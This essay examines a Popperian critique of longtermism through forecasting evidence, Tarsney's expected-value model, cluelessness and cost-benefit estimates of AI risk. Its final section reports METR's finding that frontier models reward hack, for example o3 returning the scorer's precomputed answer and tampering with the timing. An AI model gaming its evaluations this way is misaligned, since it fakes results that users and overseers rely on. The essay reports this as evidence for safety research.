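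The distinction is real, but it doesn't divide the two subjects as neatly as Masrani suggests. More carbon dioxide means more warming because of the greenhouse effect, but how much people will emit depends on politics and technology. A forecast of the temperature in 2100 therefore combines a law with guesses about society. Masrani is also sceptical of long-range climate forecasts in the paper's appendix, citing a 2008 survey in which only 19% of climate scientists thought that models did a good job of projecting sea levels fifty years ahead. Climate is therefore an awkward example of successful long-range prediction.

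Laws are also not enough for prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that we can forecast eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and that modern society is none of these. But trends can be quite reliable when we understand what keeps them going. Everyone who will be 60 in 2080 has already been born, so demographers can say a fair amount about how many 60-year-olds there will be that year.

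Masrani is still right that climate scientists have a tested theory linking emissions to warming, while no comparable theory links computing power to an AI that kills everyone. Daniel granted that climate researchers have more data and a better-defined problem. That is a large difference in degree, and it should make us much less confident about AI forecasts. But Daniel also had a good reason not to limit ourselves to the better-understood problem, since a projection of warming in 2100 isn't much use if AI kills everyone in 2050.

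### How good are long-range forecasts?

"Long-range" usually refers to a much shorter period than longtermists have in mind. The EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* mentions a threshold of ten years, whereas Greaves and MacAskill's "very long run" starts after a hundred years.

Masrani quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments and wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the "excruciatingly obvious" and some lucky hits. As an example, Tetlock says nobody in 1940 could have predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, then an unknown army officer, would win the 1952 US presidential election.

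Tetlock later found limited evidence that expertise can help with long-range forecasting. In 2023 he and three colleagues published results for forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. The researchers had deliberately chosen subjects that change slowly. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders.

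Technology forecasts bear more directly on Popper's second step, because they are partly forecasts of what people will learn. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed. A technology counted as existing if anyone in a developed country had tested a finished system, put it on sale or used it even experimentally. Kott and Perconti rate the overall accuracy as "quite high", which counts against the strong reading of Popper. However, they left out vague forecasts and asked only whether a technology was available, which is easier to predict than what people would do with it.

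Their review of earlier studies gives a more mixed picture:

| Forecasts | Years ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Technology events with a stated date | 1–10 | 38–39% successful |
| Technology events with a stated date | 11 or more | 14% successful |
| Mental health care, made in 1981 | 30 | 13 of 18 right |
| Computers and communications, made in 1967 | 33 | about 80% right |
| Other technologies, made in 1967 | 33 | less than about 50% right |

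In the first two rows, a forecast could miss the stated date by up to 30% of the time ahead and still succeed, so a 20-year forecast could be six years out. The 13 out of 18 is less impressive than it looks, because someone tossing a coin for each answer would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

There is less evidence on catastrophes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) checks a set of forecasts that futurists and biosecurity experts made about biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their probabilities add up to 2.75 expected attacks using the middle of each range and 5.4 using the top, but apparently only one occurred. If the attacks were independent, the chance of at most one would be about 25% with the lower total and about 3% with the higher. So the forecasters were probably too pessimistic, but one set of forecasts can't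 show by how much.

*Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves and colleagues, includes predicting and controlling the far future among its four main questions. David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt's chapter covers the prospects for forecasting it. Bernard had earlier paid people for accurate forecasts of what development programmes would achieve after two to nine years, which shows how short the horizons are in research where forecasts can be checked against outcomes. In another chapter, Ilan and Shakked Noy argue that academic economics discourages long-run research by rewarding carefully identified causal estimates, which require large datasets.

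None of this is evidence that anyone can predict events a thousand years ahead, or that prediction fails beyond a sharp boundary. Accuracy seems to fall at different rates for different subjects, and a longtermist needs to know whether it falls faster than the stakes rise.

### Tarsney's model

Tarsney takes up that question in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Tarsney accepts probabilities and expected values but asks whether our influence on the future fades so quickly that near-term effects matter more. In *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)*, MichaelA (2021) judged Masrani's critique "quite weak" but called Tarsney's one of the best arguments against longtermism.

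He specifies that longtermists have to predict how a choice made now will change something that matters. We can safely say that the observable universe will contain more than 100 stars in a billion years, but we can't do anything about it. Shining a laser pointer at the sky will change where some photons are in a billion years, but that change won't matter to anyone.

Suppose a grant raises by p the probability that the world will be in a better state, such as having a surviving civilisation. Let v(t) be how much better that state is per year, t years from now. Later events may wipe out the difference. Some other disaster might kill everyone anyway, or, if humans do die out, another intelligent species might evolve and take their place. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that none has happened by year t is e⁻ʳᵗ, and the expected benefit is

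p × ∫ v(t) e⁻ʳᵗ dt

with the integral running over the whole future. If civilisation stays the same size, this comes to pv/r. If it spreads through space at a steady speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, and the benefit is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴. Halving r then multiplies the benefit by 16 instead of 2.

Tarsney compares $1 million spent on preventing extinction with $1 million spent on public health, which he assumes buys 10,000 years of healthy life. He uses a deliberately low p of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If we settle space, preventing extinction has the higher expected value as long as r is below about 1 in 7,000 a year. If we stay on Earth, r has to be below about 1 in 80 million a year. A species that lasts a million years on average has an extinction rate of 1 in a million a year, which is far above the Earth-only threshold.

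The value of p matters just as much. Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about AI grants implies a p of 10⁻⁸ for $1 million, which is 500,000 times larger. With that figure, preventing extinction has the higher expected value even if humanity stays on Earth, as long as r is below about 0.6% a year.

Nobody knows r, so we should average over the possibilities, and the average favours longtermism. For someone who is 99% sure that r is 1 in 10,000 and 1% sure that it is 1 in 10 billion, preventing extinction has about 20% more expected value than public health, even with Tarsney's low p and the assumption that humans never settle space. Almost all of the value of preventing extinction comes from that 1%. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for anyone willing to maximise expected value whatever the odds, but on some plausible views of the world it depends on tiny probabilities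 of astronomical payoffs.

I​n this model, unpredictability makes the benefit smaller but never turns it into a harm. The value of p is positive from the start.

### Not knowing the sign

Hilary Greaves has argued that for many actions we don't know whether the long-run effects are good or bad. Sometimes this doesn't matter. Helping a stranger across the road might change who is born a century later, but we have no more reason to expect a tyrant than a saint, so the possibilities cancel out. She uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Bed nets, for example, change the size of future populations, which may affect economic growth, conflict and the risk of extinction. In a talk that Masrani quotes at length, Greaves says she feels "thoroughly clueless about even the sign" of those effects, but is sure they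 are bigger than the effects charity evaluators measure.

Masrani calls this "not being able to see into the future", and says nobody should expect trials to reveal what will happen in a thousand years. That is true, but it doesn't answer Greaves's objection. If all consequences count, and the unmeasured ones are larger, someone who gives to bed nets because of a trial still has to explain why the choice should be based on the measured ones.

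Greaves considers five responses and leans towards choosing actions for their long-run effects from the start. To find them, she suggests looking at what convinced longtermists fund, which is typically work to prevent extinction. Masrani calls this circular: longtermism gets us out of cluelessness because longtermists think it does. The charge is a little unfair, because Greaves goes on to argue that even a slightly lower chance of early extinction would be worth an enormous amount in expectation. But this assumes that we can tell which actions lower that chance. A safety grant could speed up a dangerous technology, or reassure people who ought to be worried. Greaves needs an argument that we are less clueless about such grants than about nets, and she doesn't give one in the passage.

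### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Cluelessness gets worse if some important possibilities, like MacIntyre's wheel, cannot be conceived of in advance. In his first essay, Masrani says that someone living in 1200 could not have had the thought that people would invent the internet in the 1990s, so they could not have given it even a low credence. Calculating an expected value requires a list of outcomes, and this person's list would have been missing most of the ones that mattered.

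Decision theorists call this unawareness. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that someone who discovers a new possibility should keep the ratios between the old probabilities the same. If you thought rain was 60% likely and dry weather 40%, and then learned that snow was possible and gave it 10%, you would move to 54% and 36%. This rule helps after the discovery, but it doesn't determine how much probability to set aside beforehand for things you haven't thought of, let alone what value to give them.

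Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025, in *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance*, that we know too little to justify a single probability and should use a range instead. Almost any grant could then come out better or worse than doing nothing, depending on which probability in the range we use. He concluded that we have no reason to prefer one action to another on the basis of its total consequences.

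The philosopher Adam Elga argues against using ranges of probabilities. Suppose you are offered two bets in turn. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but someone with a wide enough range of probabilities for rain may reasonably refuse each of them. DiGiovanni answers that you can avoid this without a precise probability for rain, by committing in advance to take the second bet if you refuse the first. Even if Elga is right that we should never give up a sure gain, it doesn't follow that our best guess about the next million years is worth acting on.

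DiGiovanni's conclusion wouldn't justify donating to bed nets, because they have unforeseen long-run effects too. To choose them anyway, a donor needs some reason to give more weight to the effects we can foresee. Masrani finds one in Popper, who wrote that "our immediate duties are undoubtedly to the present generation and to the next". As MichaelA pointed out, this is a claim about what we owe people, which could be true even if we could predict the future perfectly.

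## Does the objection weaken the case for working on AI risk?

Popper's remark about our immediate duties and the rule Masrani would put in place of longtermism both come from *Utopia and Violence* (Popper, 1948), an address Popper gave in Brussels in June 1947. In it, he tells reformers to fight "concrete evils" such as poverty, disease and illiteracy directly, and not to work towards a distant ideal society. He thinks people can agree fairly easily on the worst evils, because they suffer them or meet others who do.

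Popper describes utopians as people who first decide what the ideal society looks like and then treat politics as the means of reaching it. Science cannot settle which ideal is best, so utopians with rival ideals are likely to fight. Reaching the ideal also takes a long time, and people will change their minds along the way, so planners who want to keep to the original goal have to suppress criticism. Popper adds that anyone who sacrifices the present for the future will have the same reason to sacrifice each later period for the one after it.

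This criticism fits some longtermist projects better than others. Shivani's grant to improve a future world government comes fairly close to designing a distant society, but preventing extinction doesn't require such a design. Freitas-Groff, who takes the worry about utopianism seriously, pointed out in the forum thread that avoiding very bad outcomes is not utopian. Popper seems to have agreed. In the same address he warned that the new weapons might destroy civilisation within a decade, and he saw no reason why an international court and police force could not suppress wars of aggression.

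Popper's rule therefore allows work against a catastrophe that has not happened yet. But atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities by 1947, which made nuclear war a concrete evil in a way that human extinction caused by AI is not.

### Learning from mistakes

In *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, Chugg argues that people make progress by trying out solutions, finding out what goes wrong and fixing it. Solutions create new problems, as when cars led to accidents and pain relief led to an opioid epidemic. Before the industrial revolution, nobody could have foreseen the need for an eight-hour day. The problems of the distant future will depend on solutions that nobody has found yet, so people who work on those problems now are guessing and will never learn whether they guessed wrong. Chugg says that if people had adopted longtermism a century ago, they would have ignored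 measles, HIV/AIDS and factory farming.

Cotton-Barratt agreed that work on hard-to-imagine futures may achieve nothing or even do harm, because the feedback is poor. But he denied that longtermists should ignore the present. He thought the effects of our actions over the next century matter mainly as means to a good long-run future. In his view, relieving acute suffering and helping people make better decisions serve that end, and working on present problems also improves our judgement about later ones. He would still give extra money to existential risks for now, as a form of triage, because so few people work on them.

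Chugg answers that attention is zero-sum, so time spent guessing about future problems is taken from current ones. That is true of every priority, including choosing malaria over education. A more damaging objection would be that if treating a child's measles matters mainly as a means to a better far future, the child's claim on our help depends on a forecast that nobody can make with much confidence. Cotton-Barratt replies that even a longtermist has practical reasons to care about people for their own sake, which is probably right, though practicality is an odd reason to vaccinate a child.

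Chugg's own principle supports the longtermists on extinction. He says the best we can do for the future is to protect our ability to make progress and correct our mistakes, and extinction would leave nobody to do either. He would keep working on nuclear war and pandemics because they already exist and matter however many people live in the future, but he doesn't list AI among these problems.

### Counting only the people alive today

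We can test whether the case for working on AI risk depends on future people by taking them out of Shivani's calculation. Suppose that $1 billion of grants reduces the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, as Greaves and MacAskill assumed in 2019, and that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. The grants would save 80,000 lives in expectation, so Shivani's $10,000 would save 0.8. Spent on malaria nets, it would save about 3. The grants would match the nets if $1 billion reduced the risk by about 0.0036%.

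Without the far future, AI safety goes from being about 35,000 times as good as bed nets to less than a third as good. The two are then close enough that a modest change in the 0.001% guess would reverse their order. The 2021 version of that guess was based on only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. With a 10% chance, which is Toby Ord's estimate for the coming century, and the same share of cases averted, Shivani's gift would save 80 living people in expectation.

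These figures slightly overstate the case for AI safety. Nets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, and many of today's adults would die before a catastrophe late in the century.

A weaker form of longtermism would give the far future weight without letting it outweigh everything else. If the whole far future counted for as much as everyone now alive, Shivani's gift to AI safety would be worth 1.6 lives, still fewer than the nets would save. On this view, someone who wants large sacrifices from people alive today has to show that those sacrifices would achieve a lot.

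In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies governments spending much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations don't matter at all. They think the longtermist argument is unsuitable for guiding policy in a democracy, because it would also justify imposing extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in risk.

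The calculation comes out differently for a government because it is willing to spend more to save a life. US agencies have typically been willing to spend roughly $10 million to prevent one death among their own citizens, whereas Shivani can save a life abroad for $3,500. At $10 million a life, a $1 billion programme has to save only 100 Americans in expectation, out of about 340 million. The table shows how much $1 billion would have to reduce the risk in each case, for comparison with the assumed 0.001% reduction.

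| Whose lives count | Cost of saving a life another way | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ future people | $3,500 | 0.00000003% |
| Everyone alive today | $3,500 | 0.0036% |
| Everyone alive today, plus a far future of equal weight | $3,500 | 0.0018% |
| Americans alive today | $10 million | 0.00003% |

The American government could therefore still justify spending on AI safety if the assumed 0.001% were thirty times too high, but a donor who could buy bed nets instead could not.

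Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's risk estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a 17% risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. That is about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. After allowing for survivors and for people who die of other causes first, they put an American's chance of being killed in such a catastrophe in the next decade at about 1%, or ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

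AI accounts for a little over half of that 1%. Without it, the same method gives a risk of about 0.45%, so someone who shares Chugg's priorities can accept much of the argument and leave AI out. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and they note that machine learning researchers in one survey gave implausibly different answers to slightly different questions. They still use the estimates because, they argue, the exact figures often don't matter as long as the risk is above some low level.

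### Does a probability of doom mean anything?

Masrani and Chugg would not accept even that much. About four years after the essay, they discussed the question on a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira, a software engineer who has feared extinction from AI since 2007. Shapira asked each of them for a "P(doom)", the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. Chugg declined because any number he gave would change from day to day and he would not bet on it. Masrani compared the fear of superintelligence to the fear of a Mayan apocalypse, though he allowed that he might have missed part of the argument. He does worry about autonomous weapons and face recognition.

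Chugg's best point was that astronomers have counted asteroids and can calculate their paths, so the probability of an impact summarises a good deal of knowledge, but nobody has a comparable model of geopolitics. If we assign a probability to nuclear war or an AI catastrophe anyway, it looks like the same kind of number as the one for asteroids, and people may compare the two without asking where either came from.

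Shapira did better with a question about the Cuban missile crisis. He compared humanity's next hundred years to walking across a bridge, and Masrani said the bridge seemed solid to him. Shapira asked whether he would have said so on the worst evening of the crisis, and Masrani said he would not. So Masrani does judge the danger to be greater at some times than at others, and he changes his mind when the news changes.

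He can do that without numbers, just as we can say that one friend is more reliable than another without measuring reliability. But when Shapira asked whether the chance of human extinction in the next century was more than one in a million, Masrani refused to answer that too. This is harder to defend, because someone deciding whether to fund AI safety needs some idea of whether the risk is big enough to bother with, even if they don't need a precise probability. Anyone who compares the risk to the Mayan apocalypse seems to have already decided that it isn't.

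### Two critiques that don't depend on Popper

David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, accepts the use of probabilities but wants evidence for them. The highest estimates of the value of preventing extinction assume a "time of perils", in which existential risk is perhaps 10–20% this century, soon falls by a factor of ten thousand or more, and stays low for a million years or longer. Thorstad finds this implausible. He complains that longtermists often reply that a 1% chance of its being true would be enough, without giving any new reason to believe the 1%.

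Thorstad objects that anyone can name scenarios with enormous stakes, such as a dictator called Carol torturing all living beings for a very long time. Many of these scenarios contradict each other, so most must have tiny probabilities, and giving one of them even a 1% chance is a strong claim. Probabilities also shrink quickly when multiplied. If an argument needs five independent claims and each has a 1% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is one in 10 billion.

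The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the people Thorstad criticised, replied that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default and leave all the arguing to the other side. Chappell is right, but this leaves two people with different starting points and very little evidence to bring them together, which is much what Masrani complained about.

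The present-lives calculation doesn't depend on a time of perils, because it counts only people who are alive now. But Thorstad also wants better evidence that AI poses a significant risk in the near term and that we can do something about it, and this demand does affect the calculation.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. No past cases resemble extinction by AI, so its risk can't be estimated the way an insurer estimates risks. There is also no theory for calculating it, as there is for asteroid impacts. Estimates therefore rest on the judgement of forecasters, and nobody can check how good they are at predicting events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

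If they are right, Shulman and Thornley's wide margin is less reassuring, because nobody can vouch for the estimate behind it. But governments may still have good reason to act. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both groups treat alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) as an unsolved problem. They support independent audits and transparency from developers, and they want to keep AI from running critical systems on its own. People can support these measures even if they disagree widely about the probability of doom.

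Narayanan and Kapoor had set out their wider position in April 2025, in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually as people and organisations learned to use them. Since nobody can say which dangers will turn out to be real, they want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with whatever goes wrong. That is a case for working on AI risk, though much of the work would be quite different from what Shivani was considering funding.

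### How the remarks on AI have aged

In the last essay of the series, Masrani gave "the sun will not explode tomorrow" as an example of a reasonable prediction, and "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as a "completely nonsensical" one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. He also mocked the idea that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was closer to superintelligence than GPT-2.

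Those remarks have aged badly. In July 2025, four years later, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Olympiad problems are clearly stated and judges can check the answers, which isn't true of much of the work people do, so people can still argue about whether AGI is close. But Masrani's fifty years run until 2071, and it is hard now to see the prediction as nonsense.

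Masrani could reply that a trend can continue for five years without becoming a law, and that nobody in 2021 could have described the discoveries that kept this one going. Both points are fair, but people who extrapolated the trend had a better idea of what was coming than people who dismissed it.

Rob Brekelmans, who had given Masrani feedback on the first essay, made a more careful argument in the comments under it. He wrote that we know where to collect data on climate change because it is already happening, but that nobody had built or observed a human-level AI. He accepted that people could usefully discuss safeguards but doubted that they could make concrete progress yet. Daniel answered that existing AI systems already failed in ways worth studying, such as when developers rewarded the wrong behaviour or when a system met conditions unlike those it was trained on.

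Daniel's answer looks much stronger now. In June 2025 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that leading models were cheating on its tests. In one of its main examples, OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a faster program. Instead, it found the answer the scoring system had already worked out, returned that, and interfered with the timing.

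When a model cheats like this, researchers can find out how, change its training or the task, and run the test again to see whether it behaves better. Work on present AI systems therefore provides the kind of feedback that Chugg said distant problems don't give us. It also fits Popper's rule reasonably well, since people already rely on these models to write programs, and a model that fakes its results can harm them.

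Such tests provide much less evidence about the chance of extinction. Even the rate of cheating varies between tests, with o3 cheating in about 30% of its runs on one set of METR's tasks and in less than 1% on another. To estimate the chance of extinction, we would also need to know how often such failures will happen outside tests, whether more capable systems will fail in the same way, and whether people could still stop them. Researchers can study some of this, but nobody has data on people trying and failing to stop a much more capable system. A donor can check whether a safety grant has made cheating rarer in tests, but would still have to guess how many lives it saved.
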